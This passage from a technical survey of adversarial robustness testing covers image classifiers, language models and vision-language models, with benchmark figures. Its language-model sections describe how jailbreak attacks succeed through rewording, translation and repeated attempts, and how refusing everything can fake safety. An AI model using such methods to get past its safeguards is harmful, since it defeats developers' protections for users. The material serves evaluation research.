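| Wood | A pattern of rings like wood grain | 91.4% |

The last column comes from a check that the attacks preserve meaning. Four people labelled each image, and their majority answer was right on 95.4% of clean images and about 91% of attacked ones. They marked 16% of the Glitch images as corrupted or ambiguous, so a model's errors under Glitch are weaker evidence of a flaw.

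The check was fairly lenient. People chose from a list of labels after being told that one was correct and asked not to use the "corrupted" option unless necessary. Someone might pick "goldfish" from a list without being able to name the object without it. Kang and colleagues also describe the study as a check on the medium strength, so it doesn't establish that images at high strength keep their meaning. Since each attack produces new images for each model, checking a sample can't show that every image keeps its meaning.

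The score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy or UA2, is the mean accuracy of a model f over the set C of core attacks:

$$\mathrm{UA2}(f)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{A\in C}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

Here $\varepsilon_A$ is the strength of attack A, which is medium unless a researcher states otherwise. Each term measures accuracy after a search for the worst change of one kind, and UA2 is the average of these terms. A model with a UA2 of 50% might resist four attacks perfectly and fail on every image under the other four. An attacker free to choose among the eight would then always succeed. Equal weights are as arbitrary here as in the mean corruption error, and a model with a high score could still fail under an effect outside these eight.

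UA2 also requires a lot of computation. The eight searches take 740 gradient steps per image at one strength, or 37 million steps for the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, while scoring a model on ImageNet-C takes 75 ordinary classifications per photograph. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) says UA2 uses only eight attacks at three strengths because of this computation, and calls for evaluation methods that require less.

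### Random and optimised versions of the same effect

Because the random and optimised versions use the same effects, comparing them separates the influence of the search from that of the kind of change. Kang and colleagues made this comparison for six ResNet-50s and added their mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C, where lower is better:

| Training | mCE on ImageNet-C | Accuracy, random versions | UA2, optimised versions |
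|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 65.7% | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 61.1% | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images) | 69.2% | 59.9% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 89.0% | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 85.1% | 40.6% | 10.0% |

ImageNet-C results follow the same pattern as those for the random versions, with the three networks trained with augmentation doing best on both and the two adversarially trained ones doing worst. Optimisation reverses the order of the two groups, which makes the results look more like those of a norm-bounded test. The caption of the original table states the relationship backwards, but the table's figures and the main text agree. Since the random and optimised versions use the same effects, this is good evidence that much of the contrast between corruption benchmarks and norm-bounded tests comes from the search.

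However, the reversal depends on only two networks. In the other four, each kind of augmentation improved all three scores, although the gains under optimisation were tiny. In another comparison, DeepAugment combined with AugMix raised UA2 only from 1.0% to 1.8%, despite its large gain on ImageNet-C.

Optimisation lowers accuracy much more for some effects than for others. In a test on 1,000 images, a ResNet-50 correctly classified 75.2% of the clean photographs and 74.8% of those with randomly initialised snow. Optimising the flakes cut its accuracy to 3.1%. Under Kaleidoscope, random polygons reduced accuracy to 6.3%, and optimisation lowered it only to 4.3%. A low Kaleidoscope score therefore indicates that a model has trouble with polygons in general, whereas a low snow score can result from rare, harmful arrangements of flakes.

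### Which models do well

Kang and colleagues' main table of baseline models includes these results:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under L∞ attack (4/255) | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training, L∞ (8/255) | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training, L2 (5) | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
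| ViT-base, adversarial training, L∞ (4/255) | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

Both L2 and L∞ adversarial training help a ResNet-50, so some robustness inside a norm ball carries over to visible effects. Kang and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline because it gives a higher UA2. But its advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack, where the L2-trained network scored 39.7% and the L∞-trained network 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the L2-trained network averaged 10.2% and the L∞-trained network 10.4%.

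ConvNeXt-V2 and DINOv2, two modern networks without adversarial training, score higher than either robust ResNet-50. Kang and colleagues conclude that a model can have a good UA2 without norm-bounded robustness, and that general progress in computer vision has partly improved worst-case robustness to visible changes. ConvNeXt-V2 is good evidence for the first conclusion, because its accuracy under the L∞ attack was zero.

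DINOv2's result is less certain. Its L∞ accuracy fell only from 16.7% at a bound of 2/255 to 14.4% at 8/255, and such a small drop is one of the warning signs of a weak attack. When Kang and colleagues replaced plain projected gradient descent with two of the attacks from AutoAttack, DINOv2's accuracy fell to 0.0% at every bound, while the L∞-trained ResNet-50's fell only from 38.9% to 33.8% at 4/255. UA2 also relies on plain projected gradient descent, so DINOv2's UA2 score of 27.7%, only 1.9 points above the adversarially trained ViT-base, may be too high as well. Another table in the paper gives DINOv2 slightly different scores, 27.2% for UA2 and 27.7% under the L∞ attack.

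A tester without access to a model's gradients can optimise images against another model and hope that they transfer, but this is a poor substitute. A small vision transformer classified 69.2% of images correctly under unoptimised effects, 60.0% under effects optimised against a ResNet-50, and only 6.5% under effects optimised using the transformer's own gradients. ImageNet-UA therefore requires defenders to allow access to gradients.

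### Rotations and shifts

Some visible changes have so few parameters that a tester can try nearly all of them. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image in each direction. They tried 31 angles and five shifts each way, or 775 combinations per image, and counted the image as a failure if any of them caused an error. They also tried gradient steps, and the worst of ten random choices:

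| How the test picks the change | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random choice | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random choices | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst of 775 combinations | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Searching with 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy about as much as choosing one angle and shift at random. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low peaks, where a gradient search stops. The harmful angles were scattered, so a model might misclassify an image at 10 and 20 degrees but not at 15. The 775 combinations seem to be enough. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports only slightly lower accuracy with 7,500 combinations in some experiments.

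*Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) points out that the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so trying every combination soon becomes impossible for more complex effects. A fourth parameter with five values would raise the number of trials from 775 to 3,875, and Elastic has 100,352 parameters. When Kang and colleagues tested their own attacks, 1,000 random trials per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while gradient search cut it to 7.2%. The better method thus depends on the effect, and a tester who used gradients for rotations would have greatly overestimated robustness.

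Rotation is also a more practical concern than optimised snow because ten random tries succeeded. A camera that records an object from several slightly different positions might capture a harmful angle by accident. Optimised snow requires choosing the position of each flake, which doesn't happen in real weather, and random snow hardly affected the ResNet-50.

Norm-bounded robustness gave little or no protection against rotations and shifts. L∞ adversarial training raised accuracy over the 775 combinations from 2.8% to 6.0% on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 26.0% to 1.2% on MNIST. Random rotations and shifts during training helped a lot on the small images, but raised ImageNet accuracy only from 31.4% to 32.9%. Even a crude search, training on the worst of ten random choices, raised it to 52.8% without lowering clean accuracy, though training took about six times as long.

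### Distances based on perception

A test that names its effects in advance will miss the rest. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, try to cover every change that people would not notice. They measure the distance between two images with LPIPS, which compares the activations that the images produce inside a neural network. If φ(x) is the list of these activations, rescaled so that no layer dominates merely because of its size, the distance is

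$$d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2$$

To attack a classifier, they search for an image that causes an error while staying within a limit ε on this distance. Projecting an image back inside the limit is difficult, so their strongest attack subtracts a penalty from its objective whenever the distance exceeds ε:

$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f(\tilde{x}),y\big)-\lambda\max\big(0,\,d(x,\tilde{x})-\varepsilon\big)$$

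The program adjusts λ until it finds an adversarial image inside the limit. A larger λ makes it more costly to exceed ε.

To check LPIPS distance against human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of images, one second each, and asked whether they were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers for seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance for each attack and strength correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. Because this result uses averages over many images, LPIPS may still be wrong about a particular one. Like DreamSim, it can also inherit the weaknesses of its neural network.

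They also used a faster version of the attack for adversarial training and tested the resulting networks on 100 ImageNet classes. The union score counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all five other attacks: L∞, L2, JPEG, a warp and a recolouring.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Union of five attacks | Strongest perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
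| Adversarial, L∞ | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training more than doubled the best union score without using any of the five attacks, but the resulting network still failed on almost every image under the strongest perceptual attack. Its advantage is also smaller on ImageNet-UA, where Kang and colleagues report a UA2 of 26.2% for perceptual training on the same 100 classes and 25.0% for their best L2-trained ResNet-50. (Their text gives 22.6% for the best norm-bounded baseline, which would make the gain larger.) Thick fog or heavy snow doesn't change what an image means but is easy to notice, so a limit based on what people notice excludes it. *Position* also notes that most work on unforeseen attacks focuses on changes people can't see, although weather and patches are visible.

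### When an attack counts as unforeseen

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defines the problem more strictly. An attack is unforeseen only if the attacker can make every change used in training and others as well. By this standard, Laidlaw and colleagues' five attacks are a weak test of unforeseen robustness, because perceptual training already covers many of the changes those attacks make.

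Dai and colleagues then ask how much worse a model can do on T than on S. They treat the model as a feature extractor h followed by a final classifier, and define variation as the average, over inputs, of the largest distance that allowed changes can put between two sets of features:

$$V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2\Big]$$

If L is the expected worst-case loss, ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the classifier's output, and σ how fast that output can change with the features, then

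$$L_T(f)\leq L_S(f)+\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

A model whose features barely move under the attacker's changes will therefore do almost as well on T as on S. But nobody can measure V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues show that low variation on S is enough when some function limits how much variation can grow from S to T. No such function exists if S contains only the clean image, because variation on S is then zero however much the features vary on T.

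Their training method adds a penalty for variation on S. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with L2 attacks, the penalty raised accuracy under all the tested attacks together from 0.33% to 9.25% but lowered clean accuracy from 88.49% to 85.75%. When Kang and colleagues combined it with perceptual training, UA2 on 100 ImageNet classes rose from 26.2% to 29.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 69.4%. These gains suggest the theory is useful, though developers can't use it to predict which unfamiliar effects a particular model will withstand.

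Combining training methods for the two kinds of test has also shown some promise. On CIFAR-10, adding PixMix data augmentation to L∞ adversarial training raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%.

### Realistic weather and generated images

Every parameter-based test needs a limit on how severe the distortion can be, such as a maximum fog density. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) optimises fog against classifiers of aerial and satellite scenes, and first measures their accuracy under unoptimised fog of increasing density. Accuracy declined gradually up to a density setting of 0.6 and then dropped sharply, which the researchers take as a sign that the fog was hiding the scene. But people might still recognise the scene at densities where the models fail, so a limit set on this basis could exclude fog that exposes a real weakness.

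A benchmark's fog-strength setting may not correspond to anything in the atmosphere. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes benchmark fog, whose severity steps are meant to look about equally far apart, from fog simulated using depth, scene geometry and light. The worst fog a rendering program can produce might never occur outdoors. Searching a physical simulation for the worst fog would give better evidence about a car or drone, if the simulation is accurate.

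Some recent attacks replace hand-written effects with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. *ScoreAdv* (2025) uses the gradient of the classifier under attack to nudge the image towards a chosen wrong label at each step, and blends in a reference image to guide the result. *VENOM* (2025) generates adversarial images from text descriptions. Such attacks could change an object's pose, lighting and surroundings together, which none of the eight core attacks in ImageNet-UA does.

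Kang and colleagues avoided generative models because the changes these models make are often hard to bound and the models can be unstable. Without a bound, a tester can't define worst-case accuracy over a fixed set of changes, and results from two generators are hard to compare. The generator may also draw a different object from the one intended, so a classifier's answer that is marked wrong could be correct. People would have to label the generated images before anyone could count the classifier's errors.

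## Testing language models, where text has no natural norm

Text is discrete. Every edit adds, removes or replaces a whole character or word, so text has no equivalent of brightening a pixel by one step in 255. Projected gradient descent takes small steps through a continuous space, so it can't search text directly.

The number of edits is also a poor guide to meaning. Adding "not" to "The film was good" takes one edit and reverses the meaning, while rewriting it as "I enjoyed the movie" changes nearly every word and keeps much the same meaning. A limit on pixel changes can likewise include images with a different label and exclude images with the same one, but researchers can lower it until every image within it keeps its label. They can't do this with text, because even the smallest possible limit, one edited word, allows adding "not".

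### Counting edited words

The most direct substitute for a norm limits the number of edits anyway. If e(x, x′) is the number of word edits needed to turn text x into x′, the perturbation set is

$$S_k(x)=\{x' : e(x,x')\leq k\}$$

This set grows quickly with the number of words replaced. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 20-word sentence has about a million versions with one word replaced and about 475 billion with two. Attack programs therefore usually look for the words that most affect the model's answer and try replacing those.

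Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) combined a limit of this kind with human checks in *Adversarial GLUE*. They ran a range of attacks on five standard language tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They discarded word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words, or three in a 20-word sentence, and kept only texts that fooled all three models used to create them. Five people then labelled each remaining text, and it stayed in the benchmark, AdvGLUE, if at least four chose the original label.

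The filters removed around 90% of the texts. The paper's abstract attributes all of these rejections to changed meanings and misled annotators, but the paper's detailed figures don't support that. About 60–80% of the texts failed the automatic checks because they didn't fool the other models or changed too many words. Annotators reviewed the rest, disagreed too much on 30–40% of them, and gave a different label to 20–30%. Changed labels therefore account for at most about 12% of all the generated texts. But they account for up to 30% of the texts that annotators saw, so the automatic checks did not guarantee that a text kept its meaning.

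ELECTRA, one of the strongest language models of the time, averaged 93.16 on the unaltered tasks and 41.69 on AdvGLUE. The attacks targeted BERT and RoBERTa, so 41.69 is not a worst-case score for ELECTRA. The score is also low partly because AdvGLUE, like ImageNet-A, selected examples that had already fooled similar models. AdvGLUE is a fixed collection, so it is closer to a difficult distribution-shift benchmark than to a norm-bounded test.

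### Bounding the word vectors

A language model converts each word or fragment of a word into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These numbers are continuous, so a tester with the model's weights can use a norm-bounded test. The tester adds a change δᵢ to the vector of each word or fragment i, with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε, and runs projected gradient descent as on an image.

However, almost every point in such a ball lies between the vectors of real words, so no user can type it, and an error found there may not correspond to any text. The ball also excludes ordinary rewordings. For example, moving a phrase from the end of a sentence to the beginning changes the vector at nearly every position. Each model also has its own vectors on its own scale, so the same ε can be strict for one model and loose for another. The test represents an attacker who can alter the internal values of a downloaded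 model, but not one who can only send messages to a chatbot.

Words with similar vectors can also differ in meaning. Models learn the vectors largely from the contexts in which words occur, and "good" and "bad" occur in much the same sentences. Wang and colleagues' annotation figures suggest that this matters in practice. Their attacks included TextFooler, which replaces words with others that have similar vectors, and TextBugger, which introduces typing errors. On the sentiment task, agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.20 for TextFooler's texts before filtering and 0.50 for TextBugger's. Agreement was also lower for TextFooler on the other four tasks.

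A norm on internal values can still be useful for measuring changes instead of limiting them. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses one to compare how far typing errors, formatting changes and paraphrases shift the internal states of 11 models.

### Judging free text by its effect

The remaining substitute removes the limit on the size of the change. A tester may submit any text, and the attack succeeds if the response is harmful, for example if the model complies with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. This is closer to what attackers do, because someone who wants dangerous instructions from a chatbot has no reason to stay near a particular sentence.

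The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. If a judge J returns 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, the rate over n attacks with responses r₁ to rₙ is

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(r_i)$$

AdvGLUE uses the same name for a different quantity, the share of a model's correctly answered texts that it gets wrong after an attack.

Without a perturbation set, worst-case accuracy is undefined, so the attack success rate (ASR) can't estimate it. The ASR depends on the harmful requests, the attack method, the number of attempts and the judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an estimate of an underlying probability, which researchers must first define by specifying a distribution of harmful goals, the conditions under which the attacker works and a criterion for success. Two rates are comparable if they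 estimate comparable probabilities and each estimate is valid. Otherwise, a rate of 65% for one attack and 40% for another doesn't show that the first is better. The paper likens such comparisons to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

### Typing errors, formatting and paraphrase

When a test concerns correct answers, researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by making edits that should leave the answer unchanged. An influential early benchmark of this kind, first known as PromptBench, altered the instruction given to a model, such as a request to classify a review, and left the reviews themselves alone. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, the later version of the work, measured the damage with a performance drop rate:

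$$\mathrm{PDR}=1-\frac{\text{score with the altered instruction}}{\text{score with the original instruction}}$$

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the drop is 20 percentage points, but the performance drop rate (PDR), which is relative to the original accuracy, is 25%. Replacing words gave an average PDR of up to 33% (the paper's introduction gives 39%), and typing errors gave about 20%. To imitate speakers of other languages, Zhu and colleagues also wrote instructions in six languages and translated them into English, which gave an average PDR of 22%. Translated English only roughly matches the English that such speakers write, and it doesn't test dialect.

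These figures are hard to compare with the average effect of ordinary users' mistakes. For typing errors and replaced words, the researchers' programs searched for edits that damaged performance instead of picking them at random. The researchers also attacked only their best-performing instructions. Some of these had probably done well by luck, so almost any new wording would have lowered their scores a little. At least 85% of the people who checked the altered instructions found them acceptable, but Zhu and colleagues concede that some instructions had drifted from their intended meaning.

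Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested newer models with fixed kinds of edit on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They report the drop in percentage points from accuracy on the original questions to accuracy under the most harmful kind of edit in each group:

| Model | Typing errors and spacing | Padding (quotation marks, blank lines) | Added context (personas, emotional phrases) | Paraphrase |
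|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typing errors and spacing changes lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points, including the two commercial ones. Some of GPT-5's losses may come from its restricted reasoning, though for Claude Opus 4.5, step-by-step reasoning reduced the average loss under three harmful edits only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Errors can also accumulate. When Romanou and colleagues applied two kinds of edit in succession to questions for an 8-billion-parameter model, some combinations lowered its accuracy by about 45%.

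The edits seem to have kept the questions answerable. Romanou and colleagues had a language model check samples of every kind of edit and three experts check samples of the four riskiest kinds. The edits kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases.

Paraphrasing did little harm to most of these models' scores, perhaps because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions plainer. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found larger losses of 6 to 10 points for two small models on reworded science questions. The models also got some questions right only after rewording, so more answers changed than the net loss suggests.

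Other studies test models on questions that have no correct answer. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asks models what to protect in a dilemma, such as a painting or a dog left out in the rain. The researchers had a language model reword 285 of these prompts and discarded the versions that automatic judges rejected. On the remaining 262, none of four models showed a statistically reliable shift in its overall choices, though individual choices could still have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

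*AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of creatures that models invent for other planets, found a very different result. The mean score of one model, Mistral Large 4, ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 over six wordings of the request. But the wordings were not perfectly equivalent, since one stated that the creature had "evolved" on its planet, which could reasonably affect the answer. Careful screening of paraphrases may explain some of the difference between the two studies, although they also measured different behaviour in different models.

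Changes in wording can also affect which model appears best. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open-weight models before and after each edit, and the order changed in 63% of cases. That figure exaggerates the disruption because it includes swaps between nearly equal models. The rank correlation between the original and altered orders was 0.87–0.91 for split words and extra spaces around punctuation, but only 0.63–0.67 for quotation marks and blank lines. A developer who chose between similar models using one prompt format might therefore choose differently with another.

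### The worst wording for each question

*Brittlebench* calculates its drop using the kind of edit that is most harmful across a whole benchmark, whereas worst-case accuracy uses the worst wording of each question.

The difference can be large. Suppose a model answers each of 20 rewordings of a question correctly 98% of the time, and the failures are independent. The chance that at least one rewording fails is

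$$1-0.98^{20}\approx 0.33$$

If failures are independent across the 20 rewordings, an average accuracy of 98% gives a worst-case accuracy of only 67%. Independence is a strong assumption, though, and worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 98%, depending on how the failures are spread over the questions.

Researchers often report the spread across prompts, which is the best score minus the worst. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a spread of 45.48 points for Llama-2-70B-chat, an older model whose worst score was 9.38%. According to *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), the worst wording in the same experiments was often unpredictable. A developer therefore can't rely on advising users to avoid it.

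Romanou and colleagues also measure how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording instead of from the difficulty of the questions. If pᵢ is the share of wordings under which the model answers question i correctly, then

$$V_{\text{prompt}}=\operatorname{mean}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big],\qquad V_{\text{item}}=\operatorname{Var}(p_i),\qquad \Pi=\frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{V_{\text{prompt}}+V_{\text{item}}}$$

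They call Π the brittleness score. Suppose a model answers ten questions in five wordings each and gets 45 of the 50 trials right. If the five errors fall on five different questions, V_prompt is 0.08, V_item is 0.01 and Π is 89%. If all five errors fall on one question, Π is zero, because the wording made no difference.

A high Π doesn't always mean that a model makes many errors. A model that makes only one error in the 50 trials has an accuracy of 98% but a Π of 82%. Romanou and colleagues report scores of about one half for most open-weight models and more than one quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each prompt once, so these scores also include any randomness in the models' answers, and the researchers treat V_prompt as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

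### Refusals of harmful requests

Wording can matter much more for harmful requests. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes a dataset of 11,100 human-reviewed responses from 11 model set-ups. The harmful requests succeeded 4.9% of the time in their original form, 47.8% after one simple kind of rewording, and only 6.7% with one of the automated methods that add specially chosen text to a request. A test that used only the original requests and that automated method would have made the models look far safer than they were.

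A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing everything, just as a classifier can withstand every attack by always giving the same answer. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend that every test of a defence include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to stab a balloon. They found that few studies of defences thoroughly reported the trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests.

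Beyer and colleagues' position paper describes many other weaknesses in safety evaluations. Most datasets contain short, repetitive requests in English, although earlier research found that safety training in one language doesn't reliably carry over to others and that translating a request can get a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. Beyer and colleagues admit that they don't know how best to test models in other languages, because researchers must be able to read the results and most automatic judges were trained mainly on English.

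Technical details also affect the results. When Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model in several reasonable set-ups, its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without the system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, the success rate was 47%. Two research groups could therefore report very different rates for the same attack and model without either making an obvious mistake.

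### Repeated attempts

Beyer and colleagues also criticise researchers for mixing two kinds of success rate. Some attacks submit one prepared prompt and count the result. Others keep trying until something works or the budget runs out. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% after one attempt, 18% after 20 and 63% after 100. A system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model, could therefore give a very low or a fairly high attack success rate for the same model, so readers need to know the number of attempts to interpret the rate.

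The average success rate for single attempts isn't enough to calculate the rate for repeated ones. Suppose 100 harmful requests have an average success rate of 1%. If every request has a 1% chance on each attempt, about 63 will succeed at least once when the attacker tries each of them 100 times. If one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the total stays at one however often the attacker tries.

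Chouldechova and colleagues observed a related effect when they changed the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Across 100 harmful requests, the average success rate of a single attempt hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the chances of success for individual requests became much more varied. Some requests that would always fail at a low temperature presumably had a small chance of succeeding at a higher one, so repeated attempts could eventually work. Many studies avoid this randomness by making the model pick its most likely next word every time. Beyer and colleagues object that deployed chatbots don't usually work this way, so such tests can make a model look safer than it is.

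Whether repeated attempts are realistic depends on how the attacker accesses the model. A provider might notice thousands of nearly identical requests and block the account, but it can't do this if the attacker has downloaded the model.

### Errors by automatic judges

Researchers can rarely afford to have people read every response, so they usually rely on another language model to decide which ones are harmful. Even a fairly accurate judge can distort the results when harmful responses are rare. Suppose 1% of a model's responses are harmful, and the judge catches all of them but wrongly flags 3% of the rest. The measured rate is

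$$0.01\times 1+0.99\times 0.03\approx 0.04$$

The test would report about 4%, four times the true rate, and three of every four flagged responses would be harmless.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse because the judge can err on each one. Suppose a model never produces a harmful response, but the judge wrongly flags 3% of its responses independently. The chance of at least one flag in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%, so the model would appear to fail on nearly half of the requests.

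*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that judges can make far more errors than this. Its researchers attacked four open-weight models and collected 6,642 responses that one widely used judge had flagged as harmful. People found only 1,437 (about 22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) Four other judges, tested on a balanced selection of these responses, were on average only slightly more accurate than guessing.

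That comparison with guessing applies only to difficult cases. The sample contained only responses that one judge had already flagged, so it left out the ordinary refusals that judges presumably recognise easily. Accuracy over all responses would be much higher, but the errors still matter because the difficult cases largely determine the ASR.

The judge's errors can even reverse a comparison between attacks. In one example, the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. An attack that draws many responses had the highest rate before this correction and the lowest after it. The correction removes false alarms but can't add harmful responses that the judge missed, because people labelled only the flagged ones. The corrected rates could therefore be too low.

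Using several judges doesn't solve the problem either, because on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Average accuracy rose to 70% when the researchers kept only the 41 kinds of request that were easiest to judge. A benchmark restricted to these would be more reliable, but it would leave out harms that are hard to recognise, such as subtle propaganda. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than 5 million responses and found that the resulting success rates differed by up to 25% for some attacks. They recommend reporting results from more than one judge and having people check about 100 responses whenever a study introduces a new attack or defence.

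### How much a small test can establish

Even with a perfect judge, the usual datasets of 100 to 500 harmful requests leave a lot of uncertainty about the true success rate. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 of 150 requests succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. This interval accounts only for random variation in which requests were sampled, so it would be too narrow for a system whose users write very different requests.

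Beyer and colleagues also present the case for small datasets. Strong attacks can take hundreds of thousands of model runs per request, so larger datasets would exclude many academic groups. Fifty requests can be enough to show that an attack works if it succeeds on nearly all of them. In tests of general knowledge, a carefully chosen set of 100 questions predicted scores on more than 15,000. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning has often advanced despite flawed measures. These are good arguments for small tests in early research, but they give little support to a claim that one model is slightly safer than another.

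Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts the recent criticisms of safety evaluations but argues that they don't make safety benchmarks worthless. Kaur, who works for the security company APIsec, compares two hypotheses: a model produces harmful responses to a share p of requests, or to half that share. If a test of n requests finds no harmful response, the odds in favour of the lower rate rise by a factor of

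$$\left(\frac{1-p/2}{1-p}\right)^n$$

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 requests. With that many, the factor is about 14 when p is 1% but only 1.3 when p is 0.1%, so a clean result is good evidence against a fairly common failure but almost no evidence against a rare one.

Kaur similarly argues that an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike can't distinguish between them. A less successful attack that rarely works on safe models would be a better test.

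The calculation for a clean result assumes that the requests are roughly independent, and Kaur adds that they must also represent what users will ask. Beyer and colleagues note that AdvBench's requests are highly repetitive, so they don't meet the independence assumption. If a model has learned to refuse that style of request, 520 refusals may provide little more evidence than a few dozen.

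## Testing vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and text, such as a question about the picture, and answers in text. The input text is discrete, like a chatbot's, but the picture is a grid of numbers, so researchers can run both corruption benchmarks and norm-bounded attacks on it. The results are harder to interpret than an image classifier's because the picture passes through several parts of the system before the model answers.

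### Where an answer can go wrong

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes a vision encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them as the three main parts of a vision-language model. Errors can start in any of these parts or when the image is resized beforehand.

- **Resizing.** A program usually scales the picture to a size that the encoder accepts. Small print can become unreadable at this stage.
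- **The vision encoder.** Many encoders cut the picture into small squares, called patches, and turn each patch into a vector. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 vectors. A common choice is the encoder from CLIP, a network that learned to give a picture and its caption similar vectors.
- **The join.** In LLaVA, an open model that many researchers use for experiments, a small trained layer converts the encoder's vectors into the kind that the language model uses for words. If someone replaces the encoder, this layer may no longer fit.
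- **The language model.** It may rely on the wrong part of the picture, or ignore the picture and guess from the wording of the question.

A vision-language model can look robust because it guesses answers from the question. If it never used the image, its answers would stay the same however badly a test damaged the image.

### VLM-RobustBench

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, March 2026) is the broadest recent corruption benchmark for these models. It tested 11 open-weight models from four families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. It used multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mainly tests perception, and MMMU-Pro, which asks professional-level questions with ten options each. To limit computation, it sampled a fifth of each set, 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro.

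The test alters the pictures in 49 ways and leaves the questions unchanged. Forty-two of the alterations have low, mid and high strengths, and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, have only one, for a total of 42 × 3 + 7 = 133 settings. The alterations include most of ImageNet-C's corruptions, with newly chosen severity levels, and others such as watermarks, borders and covered areas.

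The main results are for nine models that answered directly, without reasoning first. Their average losses in percentage points include these:

| Alteration | Loss on MMBench | Loss on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (enlarging the picture), high | 30.7 | 8.7 |
| Elastic warp, high | 25.3 | 8.6 |
| Upside-down flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |
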